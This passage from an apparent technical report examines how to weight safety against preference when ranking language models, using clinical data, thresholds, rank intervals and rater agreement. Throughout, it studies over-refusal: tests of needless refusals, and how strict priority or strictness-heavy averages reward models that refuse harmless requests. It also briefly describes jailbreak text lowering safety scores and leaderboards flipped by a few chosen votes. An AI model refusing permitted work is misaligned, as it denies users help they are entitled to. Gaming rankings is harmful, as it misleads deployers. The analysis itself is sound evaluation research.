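Averaging the safety tests also weights them, though perhaps nobody chose the weights deliberately. Only two of the 57 tests mainly measure needless refusals, so a plain average gives them less than 4% of the weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.47 on these two tests but averaged 0.80 overall. A deployer who needs a model to answer harmless questions about dangerous topics would want to give these two tests more weight.

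### Minimum thresholds

A threshold is easier to explain than a weight. The hospital sets the highest failure rate it will accept and takes the best-liked model that meets it. On the clinical data, a 10% ceiling leaves Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat, MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, of which Gemini has the highest preference score. Other ceilings give these results:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Model chosen |
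|---|---|
| 18.0% or more | GPT-OSS 120B |
| 7.2% to just under 18.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 5.0% to just under 7.2% | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Below 5.0% | None |

The last row shows that a threshold can reject every model if all are dangerous, an advantage over a weighted sum, which always produces a winner. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating advice that language models give in industry, uses a threshold. If advice fails a mandatory check, the framework records its combined score as "None" instead of zero, however good its other marks are. This keeps rejected advice out of the ranking.

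The drawback is that, with a 10% ceiling, a model that fails 9.9% of the time can win and one that fails 10.1% of the time can't, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital can more cautiously require the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the ceiling. If a model fails in 7.2% of 500 independent ratings, a one-sided 95% upper bound is about 9.1%, so it passes. With the same failure rate in only 100 ratings, the bound rises to about 11.5%, and the model is ruled out until the hospital has collected more evidence.

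Among models that pass the threshold, safety no longer affects the order. Under a 10% failure ceiling, Gemini ranks above DeepSeek even though it has 22 more failures per 1,000 ratings. A hospital that cares about this difference can apply the threshold first and then use a weighted sum to rank the remaining models.

*SAGE* (2026), a study of safeguards for generative AI, uses both kinds of rule. One of its tables applies a ceiling on how often a model complies with harmful requests, then ranks the models by the average of their usefulness on harmless requests and their success in redirecting users to safer help.

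The study also tests a weighted score by drawing 100,000 random sets of weights for its four components. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 60% of the sets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the other 40%. These shares hardly changed when safety had to carry at least 40% of the weight. Agreeing on how much safety should count would not have settled the choice between these two models, which depended on the other components.

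### Strict priority for safety

Under strict priority, DeepSeek-Chat wins on the clinical data because it has the lowest failure rate. Its margin over the next-safest model, Llama 3.3 70B, is 1.8 points, but a margin of 0.01 points would have been enough. Preference would count only if two failure rates were exactly equal, which rarely happens with percentages based on many ratings.

Strict priority can therefore let sampling noise override a large difference in usefulness. Treating small differences in safety as ties reduces this problem but can create cycles, as an override with a minimum gap does. Fixed bands, such as under 5%, 5% to 10% and over 10%, avoid cycles because each model belongs to one band regardless of how other models score. However, as with a threshold, a small change in measured safety can abruptly change a model's ranking at each boundary.

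Strict priority also rewards a model for refusing everything. If clinicians rated every refusal as harmless, such a model would have a failure rate of zero and would rank first, even if it was useless. A very large safety weight has the same effect. Under a threshold, the model would be eligible but would probably rank near the bottom on preference. A threshold is usually better for a hospital that wants to rule out dangerous models without choosing a useless one.

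### How rescaling changes a weighted ranking

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the preference scores. If the hospital uses w = 0.05 with log-odds, Gemini comes first. If someone converts the scores to Elo points and leaves the weight at 0.05, GPT-OSS returns to first place, because it leads Gemini by about 16 points and the penalties differ by only about half a point. The weight would have to become about 8.7 to keep the same ranking.

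Many tools avoid mismatched units by putting every measure on a scale from 0 to 1. *HugSelect* (2026), a system that helps users choose among published models, does this before adding the weighted scores. A common method gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 1, but the ranking can then depend on models that have no chance of winning.

On the clinical data, the preference scores span 1.52 units, from GPT-4o to GPT-OSS, and the failure rates span 13 points. Equal weights on the rescaled measures therefore amount to w = 1.52/13, or about 0.117, and Gemini ranks first. If the hospital adds a very unpopular model with a preference score of −1.2 and a failure rate of 10%, the range of preference scores grows to 2.02 and the effective weight rises to about 0.155. DeepSeek then ranks first, even though the rescaled measures are still weighted equally and the data on Gemini and DeepSeek are the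 same.

Ranking models by their distance from reference points has the same problem if those points come from the candidates. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) describes TOPSIS, a popular method that favors models close to an ideal point and far from a worst one. Analysts usually build these points from the best and worst values among the models they are comparing, so adding a poor model can move the worst point and change the order of the good models.

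Fixed reference points prevent such reversals. A hospital could set a failure rate of 0% as the best value and 20% as the worst, whichever models are available. It could also state the weight in familiar units, such as by treating one percentage point of failure rate as equal to two percentage points of win rate.

### Mean ratings and failure rates

The choice of safety measure can matter as much as the weight. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest mean harmlessness rating, 1.19 compared with 1.16 for DeepSeek-Chat, but DeepSeek has the lower failure rate, 5.0% compared with 6.8%. Strict priority therefore selects Llama if the hospital uses means and DeepSeek if it uses failure rates. The 95% intervals for the two means overlap almost completely, so the evidence for choosing Llama would be very weak.

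Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Meditron version of Llama have nearly the same mean, 0.92 and 0.93, but Meditron fails about twice as often (14.8% against 7.2%). This difference is lost in the mean because good answers offset failures.

Using means also changes the safety weight required to put Gemini first. With the score θ + w·(mean rating), GPT-OSS stays first until w reaches 0.9, because its mean is only 0.10 points below Gemini's. With failure rates, where the gap is 10.8 points, a tiny weight is enough to put Gemini ahead.

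The failure rate counts a misleading answer rated −1 the same as a dangerous one rated −2. If severe failures matter much more, the hospital can count them separately or give each several times the penalty of a milder one.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, show that a model's safety score depends on how its results are summarized. They tested 18 models on safety questions that they reworded or placed in simulated work settings. They scored each model in two ways, by averaging its results across all versions of each question and by counting only its worst result on each question. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the order of the models could also change.

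### Where a weight can come from

A weight estimated from votes gives the hospital a starting point, but raw preference scores already include it, so the hospital should not simply add it again. Voters may also be wrong, or may face different risks than the hospital's patients do.

Elhassan and colleagues' results also suggest that a weight estimated in one specialty may not suit another. When they repeated their analysis of clinicians' votes in separate specialties, safety ratings accounted for 34% of the explained preference in urology, 42% in surgery and 46% in internal medicine. These shares can't serve as weights themselves, because they are affected by the same overlap between safety and surface features as the overall figure.

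A second approach calculates the weight from expected harm:

w = 0.01 × q × H / b

Here q is the share of failures that lead to real harm, H is the average cost of that harm, and b is the value per answer of one extra unit of preference score. The formula includes 0.01 because w applies to one percentage point of failure. Suppose one unit of preference saves clinicians $5 of time per answer, and each harm costs $50,000. If one failure in 1,000 causes harm, w is 0.1 and Gemini comes first. At these dollar values, Gemini leads when the share of failures that cause harm is between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 690. GPT-OSS leads below that range, and DeepSeek leads above it.

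This calculation requires the hospital to state its assumptions, and it shows why two deployments might need different rankings. A doctor who checks every answer will catch many errors, which lowers q, while a patient using the same model at home may catch few. But q is hard to know. Elhassan and colleagues caution that rubric scores do not measure what happens to patients, and a preference score may not translate into any time saved.

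Regulation is more likely to set a duty or a threshold than a rate for trading safety against preference. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which technical tests would provide meaningful evidence. A hospital can't derive a safety weight from such a duty, though a regulator could set a maximum failure rate for a particular use.

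That leaves the deployer's own judgement, and *When Is Smaller Greener?* describes several ways to elicit it. In the analytic hierarchy process, the deployer compares the criteria two at a time and says how much more important one is than the other. In other methods, the deployer gives the worst acceptable result on each criterion (the reservation level) and the hoped-for result (the aspiration level). Some methods also work when the deployer can give only partial information about the weights.

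A rough estimate of how much safety should count is often enough to choose a model. To choose among the three leading models in the clinical study, a hospital only has to estimate how much win rate it would give up to avoid one failure in 100 ratings. Any answer between 0.2 and 3.6 points makes Gemini the best choice. A hospital that would give up about two points has a weight of about 0.08.

Some weights come only from convention. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) ranks search systems with half the weight on performance and the rest spread evenly over the other measures. This default is easy to apply, but it doesn't reflect any particular user's priorities. Other weights are implicit. A leaderboard that ignores safety ratings gives them a weight of zero, and an override implies a weight through the votes it flips. The multiplier in training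 is also a weight, which the developer sets indirectly by choosing a limit.

### Separate columns or one score

The right weight for safety depends on the user, so there is a good case for publishing preference and safety scores in separate columns, without a combined score. That way, the publisher doesn't present its own opinion about the weight as a measurement.

Some organisations already report safety separately. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard with separate leaderboards for text, vision and risks. Libra-Leaderboard also has an arena where users judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer. The leaderboard's first release did not count the arena's votes because there were too few.

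A separate safety column still involves some choice of weights. CAIS's risk score averages six tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues rank 24 models by the mean of five benchmarks, which cover risks as different as social discrimination and help with violence. They state that their results can't show that a model is safe, because the tests don't cover every risk.

The choice of tests also affects how models rank. On one HELM Safety benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and GPT-4o mini 0.849. When the researchers added text designed to get around the models' safeguards, Haiku fell to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini only to 0.765.

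Two columns can still be too coarse for a particular deployment. Clinicians found 3.6% of answers about reproductive health inaccurate or harmful, compared with 38.2% of answers about pathology. Different models and harder cases may explain some of this gap. Even so, a pathology department should check failure rates on pathology questions before applying any weight or threshold.

The main objection to separate reporting is that users who need to choose one system will combine the columns anyway. Without guidance from the publisher, some will look only at the preference column, and others will add numbers with incompatible units.

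*Dynaboard* (2021), a platform for evaluating language models, addresses this objection by letting users change the weights of different measures and see the models re-ranked. It calculates exchange rates to put the measures into common units. According to the paper, no fixed ranking suits everyone because each user gets different benefits from a model. But one of its examples is an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model with 80% accuracy. That engineer needs an accuracy threshold, which adjustable weights can't fully replace.

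Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard has a slider for a different purpose. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Capability lowers the score here because a more capable model could do more damage. Suppose model A scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and model B scores 60 and 20. A leads 80 to 60 when w is 0, but B leads 69 to 57 when w is 0.5. On Libra-Leaderboard, greater capability would raise A's score. Anyone who publishes a combined score should therefore state whether it measures how useful a model is or how much harm it could do.

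People can use a slider without understanding the result. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Participants were also less sure how the weights affected the rankings. The sample was small, and the survey measured only how well people thought they understood.

A publisher can list the switching weights, at which the top model changes, beside the two columns and let readers choose their own weight. For the clinical data, the publisher could note that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first for anyone willing to give up between 0.2 and 3.6 points of win rate to reduce failure by one point. Readers outside that range would see which other model suits them, and anyone who disagreed with a hospital's choice could point to the trade-off behind it.

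## How adjusted rankings differ from raw ones

Adjusting a ranking of language models for safety almost always changes the order somewhere, because many models on a leaderboard have nearly equal scores and a small change can swap them. A difference between the raw and adjusted rankings deserves attention only if it would also appear with another sample of votes and if safety caused it.

### Rank shifts and Kendall's tau

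The simplest measure of the difference is the rank shift, a model's raw rank minus its adjusted rank. A model that goes from fifth to third has a shift of +2. Shifts are easy to read but don't show how far apart the models' scores are, since models two places apart can differ by 0.02 log-odds or by 0.5.

Kendall's tau (τ) compares the two orderings as a whole. It takes every pair of models and counts the pairs in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs in opposite orders (D):

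τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so each pair that the two rankings order differently lowers τ by 2/66, or about 0.03.

Very different changes can have the same τ:

| Change among 12 models | Pairs reversed | Models that move | Largest shift | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs of neighbours swap | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
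| The top model falls to fifth | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.88 |

A hospital about to buy the top model would care much more about the change in the second row, so analysts should report every model's shift alongside τ.

### Rank intervals

A rank is an estimate, and another sample of votes could change it. The bootstrap simulates new samples by drawing votes at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until each sample is as large as the original. The analyst refits the scores and records the ranks for each sample, perhaps 1,000 times. A model's rank interval spans the middle 95% of its ranks.

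Elhassan and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for the raw scores but not for the ranks. Arena has a rule for converting one into the other, which it calls the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end exceeds its lower end. For the 12 models with published scores, the rule gives:

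| Model | Raw rank | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 1–2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 3–6 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.22 to 0.44 | 3–6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 3–7 |
| Pixtral Large | 6 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 3–9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 5–9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8 | −0.14 to 0.17 | 5–10 |
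| Qwen-VL Max | 9 | −0.25 to 0.03 | 6–10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | 10 | −0.38 to −0.11 | 8–11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | −0.70 to −0.37 | 10–12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.82 to −0.61 | 11–12 |

Before any adjustment for safety, Pixtral Large could rank anywhere from third to ninth. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes grouping such models into tiers. Each tier starts with the highest-ranked ungrouped model and includes the models below it as long as their rank intervals share a position. For these spreads, the method puts the top two models in the first tier, the next seven in the second and the last three in the third. An adjustment that only reorders models within a tier changes an order that the votes did not establish.

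Comparing intervals by eye is a cautious test. The 2026 paper *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* uses a more direct one, counting an order as resolved when the interval for the difference between two scores excludes zero. The intervals of the two Llama models overlap slightly, but if their errors are independent, the gap between them is 0.28 ± 0.21, so their order is resolved.

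Readers tend to look at whichever model moved most, and ordinary intervals aren't designed for that. If 12 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of being right, all 12 are right only 54% of the time, and a model that stands out is more likely than others to have a wrong interval. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends simultaneous intervals, which are wider but have a 95% chance of all being right, so they remain valid whichever model the reader picks. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) constructs them from simultaneous intervals for the gaps in Bradley-Terry scores between all pairs of models. The number of models that these gap intervals place above a given model limits how high it can rank, and the number they place below it limits how low.

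An adjusted ranking also needs a confidence interval for each model's shift from the raw ranking. The analyst can estimate this interval by repeatedly resampling the votes together with their safety ratings and computing both the raw and adjusted rankings from each sample. The two rankings share most of their data, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference between them.

In the earlier example of 100 votes, A led B by 55 to 45, and flipping the contradictory votes put B ahead by 52 to 48. The 95% interval for A's wins is about 45 to 65 before the adjustment and about 38 to 58 after it, so it's uncertain which model leads in either case. But the interval for A's loss of seven votes is about 1 to 13, which excludes zero, so the adjustment has a real effect on A.

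### What the clinical study reports

Elhassan and colleagues write that their override "materially changes model order". Several of the more conservative models rise, and persuasive but clinically weaker ones fall. They plot the raw and adjusted ranks, but their text doesn't name the models that moved or give the size of any shift. They also don't report τ, the adjusted scores or intervals for them. They warn that the new order depends on which cases each model received and isn't a definitive safety ranking.

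The override takes wins away from models whose preferred answers had lower safety ratings than the alternatives. Those models are bound to fall on average, so the direction of the moves is not evidence that the override works. "Conservative" may mean little more than "rated safer" here, since Elhassan and colleagues use the word in their conclusion for a model with a lower harmlessness failure rate than the preference leader. A real test would use ratings that played no part in the override to check whether the adjusted ranking predicts failures on new cases better than the raw one does.

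### How large a shift to expect

The contradiction rates roughly indicate how far an override can move models. Of the 5,168 votes with complete data, between 4.0% and 6.1% (about 207 to 315 votes) contradict the ratings for harmlessness or accuracy. Suppose two models are evenly matched, and the override flips 6% of their votes, all against the same model. That model's win rate falls from 50% to 44%, and the gap between the two changes by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 log-odds. Seven of the 11 gaps between neighbours in the clinical ranking are 0.13 or less, so a change of this size would reverse any of them.

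The change is smaller if some of the flips favor each model:

| Share of the flipped votes that counted for one model | Net loss in its win rate | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 points | 0.24 |
| Three quarters | 3 points | 0.12 |
| Two thirds | 2 points | 0.08 |
| Half | 0 points | 0 |

A three-to-one split would still be enough to swap six of the 11 neighbouring pairs.

Moving a model several places is harder. If a model's score fell by 0.24 and the others didn't change, Pixtral Large would drop three places and DeepSeek-Chat two. GPT-OSS would drop only one, because third place is 0.41 below it. To fall to third, GPT-OSS would need a net loss of about nine wins per 100 contests. Each contradiction takes a win from only one of the two models, so an average model loses wins to the override in 2% to 3% of its contests and gains about as many. For GPT-OSS to fall to third, contradictions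 would have to take wins from it at three or more times the average rate.

These estimates assume that the adjusted ranking uses only votes with paired ratings, but Elhassan and colleagues don't state which votes they refitted. If they kept all 26,804 votes and could flip only those among the 5,168 with paired ratings, the override changed about 1% of the total. Even if all the flips between two evenly matched models went the same way, their gap would typically change by only about 0.05. Only one pair of neighbours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma 27B, is that close, with a gap of 0.01. If all the votes were kept, a material change in the order would therefore mean that the contradictions were heavily concentrated on a few models. The number of flipped votes for each model would show whether they were.

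### How few votes can change a ranking

A very small number of votes can decide which model ranks first on a public arena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues approximated how removing each vote would affect the ranking, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

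Both votes were upsets in which GPT-4, ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have an unusually large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, removing a loss changes its score about nine times as much as removing a win.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to flipped and added votes. On an arena dataset of the same size, they changed which model ranked first by flipping three votes or dropping five. The searches are approximate and may miss smaller sets, which could explain why Huang and colleagues needed to drop only two votes. The two teams may also have treated ties differently.

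Requiring a clear lead makes a ranking harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could swap two models at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place by flipping one vote. They had to flip 12 to push the lower model far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across their datasets, the stricter criterion required 13 times as many changes on average.

Rankings from expert votes were harder to change in both studies. On MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.74%) to change the leader. They suggest that this is due to the expert annotators and the careful design of the questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the gaps between models are wide. The clinical ranking also has expert voters, but the gap at the top is narrow. Reversing roughly 45 votes between GPT-OSS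 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under 0.2% of the total, would swap them if every model had taken part in equally many contests.

These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the votes that would change the ranking most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped 30 arena votes chosen this way, τ fell to about 0.985, equivalent to reversing around 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Flipping 30 random votes hardly changed it. An override falls somewhere in between, because it selects votes by their safety ratings, which is neither random nor based on their effect on the ranking.

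An analyst can use random flips as a baseline for how much the override reorders the models. If the override changes 250 votes, the analyst flips 250 random votes in the raw data instead, refits the scores, computes τ against the raw ranking, and repeats this many times. If the override's τ is no lower than most of the random values, the override reorders the models no more than random flips typically do.

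Removing a model can also reorder the others. On the arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, which took part in 6.2% of the contests. This changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one by ten places. An adjusted ranking that leaves out a model because it lacks safety ratings can therefore differ from the raw ranking before the analyst uses any ratings.

### When the cases differ

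Models can also change rank after adjustment because they answered different questions. In the clinical study, only five of the 12 models received the ECGs, and 89.9% of the ECG answers failed. About 11.5% of all contributions to the platform involved an image.

How much the case mix affects an adjusted ranking depends on the method. An override compares two answers to the same question, so a hard case doesn't by itself count against either model. The case mix can still matter if contradictions are more common on some kinds of case than on others. A combined score that subtracts a failure rate does penalize a model for being tested on harder cases. Suppose two models are equally safe, each failing on 8% of text questions and 45% of ECGs. If one is tested only on text questions and a quarter of the other's cases are ECGs, their overall failure rates are 8% and about 17%. With a safety weight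 of 0.05 per percentage point, the second model loses 0.46 more than the first, which is larger than any gap between neighbours in the clinical ranking.

To correct for differences in the cases each model received, analysts can compare models on the same kinds of case or average each model's results using the same mix. Elhassan and colleagues recommend that future analyses separate text-only cases from those with images. The seven models without image cases have no ECG results, so reweighting cannot show how they would have done on ECGs, and all 12 models can be compared only on text-only cases.

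Text questions also vary greatly by specialty. In the study, questions about intensive care average 98 words and those about endocrinology 16. About three quarters of the surgery questions describe a patient, while most ear, nose and throat questions ask for facts or guidelines. In some specialties, the mean harmlessness rating is much lower for longer questions. In neurology, it falls from 1.35 for questions of up to 57 words to 0.41 for those over 114 words. In infectious diseases, it falls from 1.58 to −0.19, but only about eight of the 44 questions in that specialty's length breakdown exceed 57 words. Geriatrics shows no such decline.

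Small samples can make a specialty look safer than it is. Clinicians found no failures in general surgery, but they rated only 41 answers. If the true failure rate were 7%, a sample of 41 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no failures. The result is therefore not evidence that any model is safe for a department's patients.

### When raters disagree

An adjusted ranking inherits the errors in its safety ratings. Elhassan and colleagues measure how consistently clinicians rated the same answers with Fleiss' kappa:

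κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement. If 60% of ratings match and 40% would match by chance, κ is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Elhassan and colleagues found lower agreement on accuracy than on harmlessness, though they don't give the κ values. Their override treats the two criteria alike despite this difference.

With so few contradictions in the data, a small amount of error could produce all of them. Imagine that in half of all votes the preferred answer is clearly safer and the clinician rates it higher. In the other half, the two answers are equally safe, but each rating is one point too high 4% of the time and one point too low 4% of the time. The results would look almost exactly like the harmlessness ratings in the study:

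| | Preferred answer rated higher | Equal | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Imagined case, with no real contradictions | 53.8% | 42.5% | 3.8% |

The contradiction rate alone can't show whether the clinicians' contradictions are mistakes or real conflicts between preference and safety, because both would produce the same figures. If most are mistakes, flipping them adds noise to the ranking and makes it no safer.

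To tell a real conflict from a slip, a second clinician could rate the same answers without seeing the vote. A real conflict should usually reappear in the second ratings, while a slip usually won't. The analyst could then recompute the adjusted ranking with the new ratings and see which shifts remain.

The same check is useful when a language model assigns the ratings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models for safety under 12 differently worded instructions to an AI judge. The average τ between the rankings was 0.89, so two sets of instructions typically disagreed about no more than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and the reversals were mostly in the middle of the ranking. For requests involving copyright, however, the judge's results varied by almost 40 percentage points depending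 on the wording.

### When the rating measures something other than safety

Raters can agree perfectly on a measure that has little to do with safety. Refusal rate is a tempting measure because it is easy to count. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on 19 models with 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts poses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The paper calls the third group dual-use.

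Overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%. To measure whether models refused the right prompts, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J measures how well a model's refusals distinguish risky requests from safe ones. A model that refuses 95% of both has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Using refusal rate as the safety rating would therefore have placed six models above it.

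J has its own weakness as a safety measure. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Counting refusals also misses partial help. On the dual-use prompts, nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged but still gave some of what the user wanted.

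Combining several safety tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a paper written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, analysed eight benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(model answers safely) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

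where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the opponent.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns across the benchmarks. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

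Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look suspicious. An average of these three scores would count strictness twice in a model's favor and once against it. Models that refuse readily would tend to rise in a ranking adjusted with that average, even if many of their refusals were needless.

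A benchmark's name can also be misleading. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusals, but in this analysis it grouped with truthfulness. The contextual-harm factor combines AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two tests that score answers by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly measure their shared scoring method.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong labels in the safety section of RM-Bench, a test of reward models. One prompt is a question about why brown rice can't speak correct English. RM-Bench ranks an answer that explains this with an invented expression from hip-hop culture above one that points out that the question makes no sense.

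Labels can also follow an irrelevant cue. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, studied benchmarks that show a model a photograph and test whether it can judge if a user's request is safe in that scene. In one benchmark, unsafe photographs tended to be larger. A rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of cases correctly, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. They propose that every such benchmark come with a card that includes how well someone could guess the labels without seeing the scene.

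### What an adjusted ranking should publish

An analyst who publishes an adjusted ranking can include enough information for readers to judge the shifts for themselves:

1. The raw and adjusted scores, each model's shift, and τ.
2. For each pair of models, the number of votes the adjustment changed in each direction, and how many of these involved an answer that failed on safety.
3. An interval for each shift, from bootstrap samples in which the analyst reapplied the adjustment, and simultaneous intervals for the ranks.
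4. The shifts that result from flipping the same number of random votes, and the smallest number of flips found that changes the top model.
5. The adjusted ranking for text-only cases and for each large specialty, and with each model left out in turn.
6. The adjusted ranking recomputed with safety ratings from people who did not cast the votes.
7. Results on dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer, to show that the safety rating doesn't just reward refusals.

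The second and fourth items don't apply to a method that doesn't change votes, such as a weighted sum. The analyst can publish the switching weights instead. For the clinical override, the second item would be the most useful addition. With it and the raw vote counts, readers could drop or split the contradictory votes instead of flipping them, refit the scores, and see which reported shifts remain.
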